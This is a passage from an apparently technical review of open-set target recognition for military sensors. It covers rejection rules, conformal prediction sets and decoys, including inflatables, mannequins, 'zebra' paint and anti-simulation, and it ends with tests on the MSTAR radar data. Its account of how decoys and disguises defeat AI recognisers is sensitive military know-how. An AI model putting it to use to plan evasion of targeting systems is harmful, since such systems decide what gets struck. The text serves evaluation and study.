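Energy and ViM accepted fewer unseen images than confidence did, but many more wrong labels on known ones. SIRC caught nearly as many wrong labels as confidence and had the best average result on the unseen sets, but most of that gain came from images plainly different from the known classes. The closest analogue to a new vehicle variant is a class similar to the known ones, and on such classes SIRC improved on confidence by only about one percentage point.

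Multiplication also allows high confidence to cancel the novelty term. In the toy example, if h is the distance to the nearest type average with its sign reversed, the factor at x = 8 is about 280. But the doubt it multiplies is only 10⁻¹⁴, so the product is far below the 0.0003 of an average truck, and SIRC would label the unseen vehicle a truck at any useful threshold. The optimal rule avoids this by adding the novelty term instead.

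### Plug-in estimators

A plug-in estimator uses estimates of r and g in the optimal rule in place of the true values. Narasimhan and colleagues built two versions. The first uses existing scores and needs only known images. It treats a familiarity score as an estimate of f(x)/u(x) and uses its inverse as g. The second learns g from unlabelled field data.

The comparison between the first version and SIRC used the same two familiarity scores for both, one measuring the total size of an image's features and the other based on the residual. The table gives a weighted error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all rejection rates. Half the test images were novel, and accepting one counted three times as much as mislabelling a known image.

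| Rule | CIFAR-100 network, house numbers | CIFAR-100 network, textures | ImageNet network, faces | ImageNet network, textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.318 | 0.350 | 0.241 | 0.220 |
| SIRC, feature size | 0.295 | 0.325 | 0.248 | 0.226 |
| SIRC, residual | 0.270 | 0.355 | 0.178 | 0.219 |
| Plug-in, feature size | 0.223 | 0.241 | 0.337 | 0.270 |
| Plug-in, residual | 0.204 | 0.461 | 0.145 | 0.252 |

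The plug-in rule is more sensitive than SIRC to the quality of the familiarity score. In the ImageNet test, it did worse than plain confidence on all eight unseen sets when the score was feature size, but it beat every other method on five of them when the score was the residual. The builder can't tell which result to expect without knowing the unseen types.

Much of this is a problem of scale, because the optimal rule needs an actual ratio of densities, and a residual or a feature size is only loosely related to one. In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues compared the two ways of combining scores using a much better estimate of g, learned from clean examples of the unseen classes. On the unseen set most similar to ImageNet, their combined error measure was 6.1% for the weighted sum and 13.2% for SIRC with its standard settings, compared with 17.5% for confidence alone and 14.1% for the density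 ratio alone. When they tuned both combinations on the test images, the errors were 5.9% for the weighted sum and 6.6% for SIRC, so most of SIRC's disadvantage came from its settings. With the usual novelty scores in place of the learned ratio, SIRC sometimes did better than the weighted sum.

A builder who has only images of known target types should therefore start with two separate thresholds or SIRC. The weighted sum is worth using once field recordings allow a reliable estimate of g. In tests by Narasimhan and colleagues, the version that learned from field data often did best when the same unseen types appeared in training and testing, but it often did worse than the simpler version when those types differed.

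### Sets of labels

Conformal prediction avoids a combined score because it tests each known type separately. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, use it with any number of types. They treat a prediction set with several labels as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty.

In the toy example, a natural test for "truck" is to compute the share of trucks that lie at least as far from the truck average as the new object. This share is the p-value, and the label stays in the set if its p-value exceeds the chosen failure rate ε.

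| Object | p-value for tank | p-value for truck | Set at ε = 0.01 | Set at ε = 0.05 | Set at ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.3 | 0.021 | 0.089 | Tank, truck | Truck | Empty |
| x = 2.1 | 0.00004 | 0.92 | Truck | Truck | Truck |
| x = 8 | Almost 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The set at ε = 0.01 shows the right reason for rejection in the first and last rows. At ε = 0.10, however, the set for the ambiguous object is also empty, because the object is somewhat unusual for either type. The system should therefore also report the largest p-value, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call the credibility of the input. It is 0.089 for the ambiguous object and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the unseen vehicle, so an operator could tell the two empty sets apart.

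The choice of test matters as much as ε. A distance or density test ignores the other types, so it may keep several labels when one feature could have separated them. A test based on the classifier's probabilities separates known types well but can accept distant inputs. Guan and Tibshirani developed a method called BCOPS to get the benefits of both, using unlabelled images from the field:

1. For each known type, train a classifier to separate that type's training images from the field images.
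2. Score the new image with this classifier, and compare the score with those of other training images of the type.
3. Keep the label unless the new image scores lower than nearly all of them.

BCOPS splits the data in half so that no classifier scores an image it was trained on. In a simulation with ten features, the first feature separated the two known types and the second distinguished the outliers. BCOPS gave an empty set for 84% of outliers and exactly the right label for 95% of known inputs. The density test gave an empty set for 46% of outliers and the right label for 57% of known inputs, while the test based on classifier probabilities gave 20% and 94%.

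The guarantee is that, for each known type, the set includes the correct label for at least a share 1 − ε of that type's images. It still holds if the types become more or less common, whereas the error rate of "tank" labels changed in the earlier example when tanks became rare. The guarantee does not cover how many unseen objects will get an empty set.

Guan and Tibshirani use the field data to estimate the share of unseen objects that get a label. Suppose an estimated 900 of 1,000 images show known types, and 5% of images of known types normally produce an empty set. Known types then account for 855 of the sets that contain a label. If 880 sets contain a label, the other 25 must come from unseen objects, so about a quarter of the 100 unseen objects got a label. The estimate of 900 relies on finding parts of the feature space that unseen types never enter. A close copy of a known vehicle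 would break this assumption and make the system look safer than it is.

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to inputs with new labels. An ordinary set can't contain an unseen label, so if 5% of inputs have new labels, the share of sets that include the true label can fall from the promised 90% to 85%. In one of the paper's examples, half of the inputs have new labels, so at most half of the sets can be right. The method adds a "joker", a symbol that stands for every unseen label, to the set whenever a separate test cannot rule out a new label.

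The joker allows an output such as "tank or a type not on the list", which describes a possible new variant very well and which an ordinary set cannot express. But Xie and colleagues assume that the labelled data and the new input come from one population, in which some labels are simply rare. This assumption could hold for civilian vehicles on a road, where each week's recordings contain a few models that nobody has labelled before, but it doesn't hold for a weapon that an army fields after the training data were collected.

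### Reporting the reason for a rejection

Xia and Bouganis point out that a system can confuse ambiguity with novelty without harm if it must reject both. This holds for the decision to withhold a label, but the confusion can still do harm when the operator decides what to do next.

If the output is "tank or truck", it helps to look again from a different angle or with a sensor that can tell the two apart. An analyst can also compare the image with reference pictures of both. If the output is "none of these", that comparison wastes time, and the analyst should check for a sensor fault or an unusual condition, keep the image, and look for other evidence of what the object is. The digit experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues showed that the two kinds of rejection also differ in their value for retraining.

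Separate codes also make the rejection rate easier to interpret. A rise in "tank or truck" may point to a blurred sensor, while a rise in "none of these" suggests new vehicles, new terrain or a change in the sensor's output. A single total could rise for any of these reasons, or stay level while one kind of rejection replaced the other.

The reason given for a rejection should come from the probabilities, even though the decision to reject depends on costs. At x = 0.3, with 2% of inputs from unseen types, the novelty term is 0.08 and would trigger a rejection by itself, but only because the rule assigns such a high cost to labelling an unseen vehicle. The probabilities are 76% for truck, 23% for tank and under 2% for an unseen type, so the message should be "tank or truck". At x = 8, the probability of an unseen type is over 99.999%.

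Some rejections fit neither message. An object at x = 1 has an error probability of 0.018 and a novelty term of 0.041. Neither exceeds 0.05, but their sum does. The object has about a 97% probability of being a truck, and the system withholds the label only because the assigned losses require a higher probability. A third code, "probable truck", covers such cases.

| Code | When the system uses it | Follow-up |
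|---|---|---|
| "Tank or truck" | Two or more known types share most of the probability | Another angle or sensor; comparison with references for the named types |
| "None of these" | An unseen type is the most probable explanation | Check of sensor and conditions; storage of the image; search for other evidence |
| "Probable truck" | One known type is most probable, but not probable enough for a label | Confirmation by a person |

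The probability of an unseen type is only as accurate as the assumed p and g, so a coarse code on the operator's screen is better than a percentage, which would imply too much precision. If the builder can't estimate g, the system can use two separate thresholds and report whether the input failed one, and which, or both.

### Adding a flagged type to the list

A novelty flag shows that an image is unfamiliar, but people have to identify what is in it. Analysts should first group similar flagged images and move any that show known vehicles in new conditions to the training set under their existing labels. If other evidence identifies a remaining group as, say, a new launcher, the builder can decide whether operators need a separate label for it.

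The work needed to add a target type depends on the design. Guan and Tibshirani split the problem into an independent test for each type, so a builder can add a launcher test without changing the tests for tanks and trucks. A network with a softmax needs a new output and retraining, which may change every probability. The builder then has to recalibrate the network and check that accuracy on the old types hasn't fallen.

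The system needs images of the new type for calibration as well as training. With n calibration images of launchers, the smallest possible p-value for "launcher" is 1/(n + 1). At ε = 0.01, the system needs at least 99 such images before it can rule out "launcher" for any target. With fewer, "launcher" would appear in every prediction set, including those for ordinary trucks. As with any calibration set, the images should show many different vehicles.

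The share of unseen inputs and the ratio g also change, because launchers now count as known. Suppose launchers average x = 8 with a standard deviation of 1 and make up 1% of all inputs, while another 1% are still unseen and spread from −10 to 10. An object at x = 8 now has an 89% probability of being a launcher. Its score is 0.63, above the limit of 0.05, so the rule still withholds the label. Adding the type has changed the message from "none of these" to "probable launcher", which is more useful to an operator. The rule would label launchers without a person's confirmation only if they became much more common or the sensor measured something else that sets them apart.

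The builder should also run the new recogniser on the stored images that earlier versions rejected. Some will turn out to show launchers, which helps establish where and when the type first appeared. The rest remain candidates for the next addition to the list.

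## Decoys built to resemble their targets

The combined rule labels the toy decoy at x = 2.1 a truck. Decoys are designed to have features near the middle of a known class, whereas a new launcher's features depend on its own design and may be far from those of every known type.

*The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) lists ten maxims of deception from a 1981 CIA research project. One advises planners to make the victim "more certain of a particular falsehood" rather than less certain of the truth. The toy decoy does this, and it passes the tests for ambiguity and novelty more easily than most real trucks do. Ryan and Singer distinguish this from deception that increases ambiguity. A reject option copes better with deception that increases ambiguity, because withholding a label is a sensible response to doubt.

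A decoy has to match its target only in what the sensor records. Radio decoys, for example, need to imitate the signature an adversary is searching for, according to War Room, the US Army War College's online journal. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that Russia has painted outlines of aircraft on its bases. An outline might pass for an aircraft in a photograph from above, but it has no height for a radar to measure.

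### Crude decoys

Some decoys resemble their targets so poorly that a novelty score can flag them. If decoy trucks average x = 7 in the toy example, with the usual standard deviation of 1, the three-standard-deviation limit flags 98% of them.

US missile-defence tests used decoys of this sort. The interceptor has to pick out a warhead from the objects travelling with it, which in early tests included a balloon. The balloon looked about six times brighter than the warhead to the interceptor's sensor, according to *New Analysis* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) adds that the interceptor received a description of each object in advance, and that later tests left out decoys that had proved hard to distinguish. Because the balloon was a crude decoy and the interceptor already had a description of it, rejecting it is weak evidence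 that the system could reject an unfamiliar decoy.

### The indistinguishability limit

For better decoys, there is a ceiling on what any test can do. Let p(x) be the density of real targets at x and q(x) the density of their decoys. A test flags every input in some region of the feature space. The share of decoys it flags, minus the share of targets it flags, is the total of q(x) − p(x) over that region. This total is largest when the region contains exactly the points where decoys are more common than targets, and its value there is the total variation distance:

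V = ½ ∫ |q(x) − p(x)| dx.

For every possible test, therefore,

share of decoys flagged ≤ share of targets flagged + V.

V ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. The limit applies to confidence, every novelty score and any combination of them.

Suppose the measurement x averages 2 for real trucks and 2.5 for decoy trucks, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. V is then 0.20, so a test that flags 5% of real trucks can flag at most 25% of decoys. The ratio of decoys to trucks rises with x, so the best test flags everything above a threshold. A threshold of 3.64 flags 5% of real trucks but only 13% of decoys. To catch half of the decoys, the system would have to flag 31% of real trucks.

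That test also relies on knowing that decoys measure high. A novelty score based only on known trucks is set without this information, so it must flag both unusually high and unusually low values. The table compares the two tests for decoys of increasing quality, leaving out tanks. Both tests flag 5% of real trucks.

| Average decoy | V | Ceiling on decoys flagged | Best test | Test for unusual values on both sides |
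|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.99 | 100% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 92% | 91% | 85% |
| 4 | 0.68 | 73% | 64% | 52% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 43% | 26% | 17% |
| 2.5 | 0.20 | 25% | 13% | 8% |
| 2 | 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the last row, the decoys match the trucks exactly, and the system flags the same share of each, which is no better than flagging objects at random.

More training images or a larger network cannot raise the ceiling for a given sensor. If trucks and decoys produce the same distribution of images, they also produce the same distribution of any feature or score computed from them. If the images differ but the network has discarded the difference, as it did with the tall launcher's height, V is zero in the network's features but not in the images, and different training could recover the difference.

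### More looks and more sensors

Looking again at the same object helps if the spread in x comes from sensor noise. Averaging 16 independent looks would cut the standard deviation from 1 to 0.25, so the gap of 0.5 between trucks and decoys would become two standard deviations. The best test would then catch 64% of decoys instead of 13%. But if the spread comes from real differences between one truck and another, each new look measures the same value and the test still catches 13%.

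A second sensor can help much more. Suppose a thermal camera measures a feature on which decoys differ from trucks by three standard deviations. That feature alone catches 91% of decoys while rejecting the same share of real trucks, and adding the first sensor raises this only to 92%. According to Jones's Lemma, another of the maxims that Ryan and Singer list, deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels of information, but a deception becomes more believable when the deceiver controls more of those channels. If the decoy's maker also reduces the thermal difference to half a standard deviation, the two sensors together catch only 17% of decoys.

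A buyer should therefore ask which measurements would be expensive to imitate with a decoy, which depends on the setting. On the ground, most dummy vehicles can't drive under their own power, so motion helps distinguish them from real ones. Motion reveals much less above the atmosphere, where a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path because there is no air resistance.

### Inflatables, dummies and mannequins

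Both sides in the war in Ukraine use decoys, and reports from 2025 and 2026 describe many of them. Few of these reports measure how well the decoys work, and none of the reports discussed below gives an error rate for a recogniser.

Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) reports that the British newspaper the *Telegraph* found inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems on sale online, some for a few hundred dollars. One Chinese manufacturer advertises models that also imitate the heat and radio signatures of the real equipment. If that is true, a second sensor would help less than it does against a plain inflatable, but the only evidence for the claim is the company's advertising. The number of decoys Russia has imported is also uncertain. It imported at least 10 billion roubles' worth of goods from China under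 the customs code that covers such decoys, but that code also covers sports and tourism equipment.

Forces News describes a Russian video in which a drone homes in on an apparent Ukrainian rocket launcher that was, according to its designer, an inflatable decoy. Udinmwen (2026), in *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*, mentions a Russian strike that destroyed a fake Ukrainian fighter. These attacks show that the decoys worked, but not whether they deceived a person or a piece of software, or how many other decoys failed to attract an attack.

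Mannequins are a simpler version of the same idea. 112.ua's *Russians on the front line set up mannequins*, relaying the *Telegraph*, reported in 2025 that Russian troops used them to draw attack drones. In November 2026, footage showed mannequins posed as air-defence teams beside roads in occupied territory. According to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026), Exilenova+, the Telegram channel that published the footage, inferred from it that the mannequins were probably meant to counter drones that find and attack targets by themselves. Lenta.ru's *Офицер рассказал о помогшем продвижению российских войск трюке с манекенами в камуфляже* (2026) reports a Russian battalion chief of staff's claim that mannequins in camouflage had helped troops advance into the town of Kostiantynivka. The claim comes from one side, and no figures support it.

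A real tank can also serve as a decoy. A spokesman for Ukraine's 42nd Brigade said Russian troops had disguised a damaged tank as the one that had been firing, while the working tank sat in a better-hidden shelter nearby. Defense Express' *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reports this alongside a dummy rocket launcher that the brigade found. A recogniser that labelled the damaged tank a tank would be right but would miss the deception, because a type label does not cover what the tank can do.

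A decoy can also succeed without being mislabeled. Militarnyi points out that Russia's inflatable decoys force Ukraine to verify targets before using scarce precision weapons. If the system withholds a label and sends the image to an analyst, the decoy still takes up some of the analyst's time.

### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian army trucks painted with black-and-white stripes. This reverses the usual case, because the paint makes a known type of vehicle look unfamiliar. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told RFE/RL that it pushes the trucks "out of distribution" for a classifier. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) gives the same explanation, that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in the training data.

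The recogniser's response depends on how the paint changes the truck's measurement. Suppose stripes add 4 to the toy measurement, so that the average truck measures 6. A recogniser with only a confidence threshold still correctly labels it a truck, with near certainty. A distance limit of three standard deviations rejects 84% of such trucks. If the stripes subtract 3 instead, the average truck measures −1 and gets the label "tank" with a confidence of 0.98. The paint may also cause the system's first scan of the scene to miss the truck, in which case neither test runs.

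Nobody has published a measurement of the paint's effect. Newdick (2026) considers it an open question in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* and notes that infrared sensors may be less affected. According to *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (Modern Ghana, 2026), a repost of a France 24 article, one of the Russian bloggers who publicised the trucks doubted that the paint would work on modern algorithms at all. In the same article, Branka Marijan, a researcher in Canada, says the stripes would offer little protection against thermal imaging.

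In 2023 Russia began to lay tyres on the wings of parked bombers. The following year Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. This is the nearest thing to a test result, but Moore gave no error rates. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese forces are also learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that AI misidentifies them.

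A novelty flag can help or hurt, depending on what the system does with flagged objects. If it ignores them, the paint hides the truck. If it shows them to a person, the paint draws attention to the truck because, as Humphreys points out, a human can easily see through the disguise. Newdick adds that the stripes are far more conspicuous to people than ordinary green. A system that faces an adversary should therefore never dismiss an object because it can't label it.

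### Anti-simulation

Anti-simulation reverses the ordinary use of decoys by making the real object resemble the decoys. The term comes from the literature on missile defence. Public technical discussion there goes back to studies such as *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), which evaluated the national missile defence that the US was then planning. The Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System* describes the standard example, in which an attacker hides a warhead inside a balloon and releases it with dozens of empty ones.

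This works because the limit depends on V, the distance between two distributions, and an attacker can shrink V by changing either one. Copying a complicated object is hard, but putting a simple cover over both the object and its decoys may be much easier. If 29 empty balloons and the one containing the warhead look alike to every sensor, a defender who can attack only one has a 1 in 30 chance of choosing correctly.

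The balloons could each have a slightly different shape, and this variety would also make the defender's task harder. In the earlier example, decoys average 2.5 and trucks average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the enemy deliberately varies the appearance of both so that the standard deviation rises to 5, the gap between the averages stays the same but V falls from 0.20 to 0.04. The best test that flags 5% of trucks then catches 6% of decoys. A novelty score does not help, because the real object does not stand out when every object looks a little odd.

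Distinguishing warheads is difficult even without deliberate decoys, because spent rocket stages and fuel tanks travel with them. A scientific panel that advises the US government includes these objects in its definition of the problem, in a summary quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. It is harder to establish how well real countermeasures work. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* notes that comprehensive histories are rare, probably because of secrecy. The logic of anti-simulation is sound whenever the covers match, but the public evidence does not settle whether a particular attacker could make them match across several sensors.

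On the ground, the equivalent would be a working launcher disguised as a dummy or a wreck. This possibility matters most to a builder considering training the recogniser to identify decoys.

### Training a "decoy" class

A builder with images of decoys can add them to the training data under their own label. The best argument for doing so is that, in the earlier table, a test designed for decoys that average 4 catches 64% of them, while a novelty score set on trucks alone catches 52%. Mass production strengthens the argument because copies of one inflatable are likely to share faults, and classifiers are good at learning repeated faults. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) expects that a decoy may work at first, but that a system later trained on confirmed examples will label its signature as fake. Maurin, who fought in Ukraine and now runs a company that develops decoys,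 calls this a hypothesis.

Adding the decoy class also changes the object at x = 2.1 from an unseen type to an ambiguous input. With equal numbers of trucks and decoys, its probabilities become 52% for truck and 48% for decoy, so the system can report "truck or decoy".

This reduces coverage. The table, which again leaves out tanks, shows how many real trucks keep their label under Chow's threshold of 0.95 when decoys average 2.5.

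| Decoys as a share of trucks and decoys together | The system says "truck" below | Real trucks that keep the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 | Nearly all |
| 5% | 2.25 | 60% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 11% |
| 50% | −3.6 | None |

Decoy shares as high as the one in the last row do occur. Maurin cites media reports that half of the drones in Russian attack swarms were unarmed decoys with a radar signature close to that of the armed ones. In the toy example, a recogniser without the decoy class would still label everything "truck" at that share and be wrong half the time. Adding the class lowers coverage because this sensor cannot separate trucks from decoys well enough to justify the label "truck". The remedy is a better measurement, or a rule for acting on "truck or decoy".

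The training data are also likely to be misleading. A builder can label a decoy only after someone has identified it, and people identify crude decoys more often than good ones. Suppose half of all decoys average 5 and half average 2.5, and analysts identify 90% of the first group but 10% of the second. A test that flags everything above 3.64 catches 83% of the identified decoys but only 52% of all decoys. Worse, some of the unidentified good decoys may be in the training set labeled "truck", which trains the classifier to classify them as trucks.

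The most serious objection to a "decoy" class is that it can encourage anti-simulation. If operators ignore everything labelled "decoy", the enemy has an incentive to make a real launcher look like a cheap dummy, and training the class on that dummy makes the disguise more effective. The label "decoy" should therefore require stronger evidence than "truck" wherever missing a real weapon is the worse error, which the general form of Chow's rule allows. Using the label to lower an object's priority is also safer than using it to remove the object from the operator's screen.

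The class stays useful as long as the decoys it was trained on remain in use. Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to be short-lived. The classifier would need retraining on thousands of images of painted vehicles, after which the scheme could change and the cycle would begin again. Newdick had already counted at least two distinct patterns by 1 June, within days of the first reports. Moore raised the same concern, that programmers could spend a lot of time on each pattern for very little gain. A system trained heavily on stripes may also start to flag civilian objects, and Marijan gives the example of a logo on a vehicle.

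Inflatable decoys probably change more slowly than paint. An army that has stocked one design has a reason to keep using it, and Militarnyi cites Russian media reports that at least 48 million roubles was spent on inflatable decoys in 2021. But Chinese sellers offer custom designs, so a new one may arrive quickly. These are forecasts and inferences, since none of these sources measured how long a decoy class lasted in service.

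When analysts identify a new decoy by some means other than the recogniser, such as a ground inspection, they can record whether the recogniser had called it a decoy. If the share it called decoys falls from 80% one month to 40% the next, the enemy has probably changed the design, and the decoy class needs new images. Analysts should also record real vehicles that the recogniser called decoys, because a rise in these errors could be the first sign that the enemy is making real vehicles look like decoys, which is known as anti-simulation.

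## Testing with types held back from training

Field records of decoys come too late to help decide whether a recogniser is ready for service, but a builder can test it earlier by leaving a known type out of training to stand in for an unseen one. For example, a builder with images of tanks, trucks and launchers can train the recogniser on only the tanks and trucks, then show it the launchers and count how often it correctly returns "none of these".

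### Running the test

1. Hold back every image of a type, including its variants. Leaving out a random share of the images would only test the recogniser on a type it already knows.
2. Keep the held-back types out of every choice about the design, including the pretraining images, the stand-ins, the novelty score and the thresholds.
3. Write down the thresholds before anyone opens the held-back images.
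4. Run the system once and record its output for each type separately.
5. Return those types to training, hold back others, and repeat.

The second step is easy to get wrong without noticing. Suppose a builder tries 20 novelty scores on the same few held-back types and keeps the best. If every score has a true AUROC of 0.80, and the choice of types adds independent random variation with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best measured AUROC will typically be about 0.89. A builder who compares methods therefore needs two groups of held-back types, one for development and one for a single final test. Patnaik and Casasent (2007) kept all confusers and background clutter out of both their training set and their validation set in *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data*.

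Having another organisation keep the final test images is safer still. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) describes the regular independent evaluations that the MSTAR research programme ran for three years. Public images can't be used for this purpose. *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross, warns users that all of its data are "unsequestered", meaning that developers may already have worked with them.

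Rotating the held-back types matters because the result depends on which ones the builder chooses. In Inkawhich's radar experiment, each run used a new random split of the ten MSTAR types into seven known and three held back, out of 120 possible splits. But rotation tests a training method, and the recogniser put into service has usually learned from every available type. The builder should therefore permanently keep a few types out of the final system's training so that it can be tested on them.

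The held-back group should include close relatives of known types, civilian vehicles, decoys and a few objects unlike anything in training. Results for decoys should be reported separately, since a good decoy may be impossible to tell from a real target with the sensor in use. The test also needs known vehicles in new places and conditions, because without them a system that flags anything slightly unusual would score very well.

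### Counting the two kinds of rejection separately

A single rejection rate is not enough, as the toy recogniser shows. Suppose it reports "tank or truck" when its confidence is below 0.95, and "none of these" when the input is more than three standard deviations from both averages. The table gives its output for known trucks and for three unseen types, each with a standard deviation of 1.

| Objects | Known label | "Tank or truck" | "None of these" |
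|---|---|---|---|
| Known trucks | 89.8% (0.3% wrong) | 10.1% | 0.1% |
| Unseen type averaging 8 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Unseen type averaging 4 | 84% | 0.1% | 16% |
| Unseen type averaging 0 | 46% | 54% | 0% |

The system withheld a label from 54% of the objects in the last row, but the novelty test rejected none of them. The ambiguity test rejected them because they happened to fall between tanks and trucks, and an operator would read the message as evidence of a tank or a truck. The 54% therefore does not measure how well the system detects an unseen type.

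*An evaluation of open set recognition for FLIR images* made a similar separation in 2015. The researchers sorted the vehicles in a set of thermal images into wheeled vehicles, armoured personnel carriers and tanks, and held back one or more of these classes from training. They separately analysed how well the system distinguished known classes and how well the rejection threshold worked. Military radar work has its own names for the two outputs. *Combat Identification with Synthetic Aperture Radar, Out-Of-Library Identification, and Non-Declarations* uses "non-declaration" for an object that resembles more than one known type and "out-of-library" for one unlike anything in training.

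The ambiguity test needs only known types, and the risk-coverage curve and error rates described earlier are the right measures for it. For novelty rejection, most papers report one of three measures.

### AUROC, false acceptance and OSCR

AUROC compares the novelty scores of unseen and known inputs without using a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods. But two systems with the same AUROC can behave very differently in use. Suppose two systems both have an AUROC of 0.75. System A gives half of the unseen types higher scores than any known vehicle, and its scores for the other half have the same distribution as those for known vehicles. System B's scores for every unseen type follow the same bell curve as its scores for known vehicles, shifted up by 0.95 standard deviations.

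| Coverage | Unseen inputs accepted by A | Unseen inputs accepted by B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 48% | 76% |
| 50% | 25% | 17% |

System A is much better at high coverage, where a fielded system would normally operate. But it cannot detect half of the held-back types, and the mean AUROC does not show this. A builder should calculate the AUROC for each type and report the lowest as well as the mean.

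The false acceptance rate at fixed coverage is closer to what a user experiences. The tester sets the threshold so that, for example, 95% of known inputs pass, then measures the share of inputs of unseen types that also pass. As the table shows, the choice of coverage can reverse the ranking of two systems. Setting the threshold on the test images can mislead, because it guarantees 95% coverage, while a threshold fixed in advance may give much lower coverage under new conditions. In the experiment by Rainey and colleagues, a limit that passed 99% of reference images flagged at least 82% of measured images taken at a steep angle. A test should therefore fix the threshold in advance and report the coverage it produces.

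Neither measure takes account of whether the accepted known vehicles got the right label. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve does. For each threshold, it plots

correct classification rate = (known inputs accepted and labelled correctly) / (all known inputs)

against the false acceptance rate. The area under the curve summarises it, and equals the chance that a random known input is labelled correctly *and* looks more familiar than a random unseen one. If correct labels were no more common among familiar-looking inputs than among others, then

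area = accuracy on known types × AUROC.

A better classifier can therefore raise the area even if the novelty test doesn't improve. A system with an accuracy of 98% and an AUROC of 0.80 gets an area of 0.78, while one with an accuracy of 85% and an AUROC of 0.90 gets 0.77. A buyer worried about new launchers might reasonably prefer the second system. The curve also applies only when a single score controls acceptance, so it doesn't fit a system with separate thresholds for ambiguity and novelty.

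### Confusers and variants in the MSTAR tests

Most public evidence on radar comes from the MSTAR dataset. Wise and colleagues count 17,096 target images in it, covering 23 individual objects of 11 types. One type is Slicy, a metal test object made of simple shapes. Researchers published standard experiments on the dataset in 1998. Radar papers call the share of targets accepted the probability of detection, which corresponds to coverage. They call the share of confusers accepted the probability of false alarm, which corresponds to the false acceptance rate.

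*Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) traces confuser tests on MSTAR back to a filter that recognised three targets: the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-70 personnel carrier and the T-72 tank. Its developers used no confusers or clutter in training. Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004), in *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data*, extended these tests to eight targets with variants and two confusers.

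Wang, Virtue and Yu (2017), in *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification*, trained neural networks on the same three targets and used the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer and the ZIL-131 truck as confusers. The system rejected any image it classified with confidence below a threshold. At 90% detection, an ordinary network accepted 56.1% of confuser images. Training the network to pull images of the same type together reduced this to 39.9%, and also training it to push different types apart reduced it to 20.5%.

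The test used 588 target images and 548 confuser images, but it seems to have involved only five vehicles, each imaged by radar from many directions. The counts match those that Wise and colleagues list for single vehicles, such as 196 images of one BMP-2 and 274 of one 2S1. The three targets also appear to come from a collection in Alabama and the two confusers from a later one in Florida, so some of the difference between the target and confuser images may come from the ground rather than the vehicles.

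Information about the confusers, the 2S1 and the ZIL-131, may also have leaked into the system. Wang and colleagues compared settings for their training method by its test accuracy on all ten MSTAR types, which include these two. If they reused the best settings in the rejection test, the confusers had some influence on a system that was supposed to be built without any data from them.

Wang and colleagues also tested two BMP-2s and two T-72s that were missing from training, although other vehicles of both types were included. The ordinary network was 91.0% accurate on these four vehicles and 91.6% accurate on the other test images. The best version reached 97.2% and 98.5%, respectively. This suggests that a recogniser can correctly label another copy of a known vehicle. It is weaker evidence about new variants, because Wise and colleagues list only one of the four, a T-72 with fuel barrels,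 as having an unusual configuration. The public set also has eight T-72s of other versions, including one with reactive armour, and these would make a harder test.

AdaptSAPS, the problem set that Wise and colleagues released in 2003, builds such choices into ten simulated missions. A developer starts with 72 images of one T-72 and 72 of clutter. Each mission then presents 120 images one at a time and reveals after each whether it showed a target, so that the system can adapt. Confusers make up 0% to 30% of the images, depending on the mission. The 2S1 is a target here, but Wang and colleagues used it as a confuser, so results from the two tests can't be compared directly even though the images are the same.

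Xiao and colleagues used one fixed split, with seven types in training and the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 held back. The split is demanding because the BTR-70 and T-72 are closely related to two of the known types, the BTR-60 and T-62. Every method they tested got worse as unseen types were added to the test, and methods that were better at naming known types also tended to do better overall. Their accuracy figures combine known and unseen types, so they depend on the proportion of each in the test images as well as on the method.

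Newer data sets may reduce reliance on MSTAR. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (2025), for example, tests confuser rejection on SAMPLE+, which pairs simulated radar images with measured ones.

### From other vehicles to random noise

Inkawhich's experiment is the most informative MSTAR test of how similarity affects detection, because it ran the same recognisers on six sets of unseen inputs. Each recogniser was trained on seven types. One version had ordinary training, and another used the unlabelled pretraining images for outlier exposure. Both used confidence as the familiarity score. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over randomised runs.

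| Unseen inputs | Ordinary training, 25 images per type | Outlier exposure, 1 image per type | Outlier exposure, 25 images per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three held-back MSTAR types | 81.7% | 56.0% | 84.0% |
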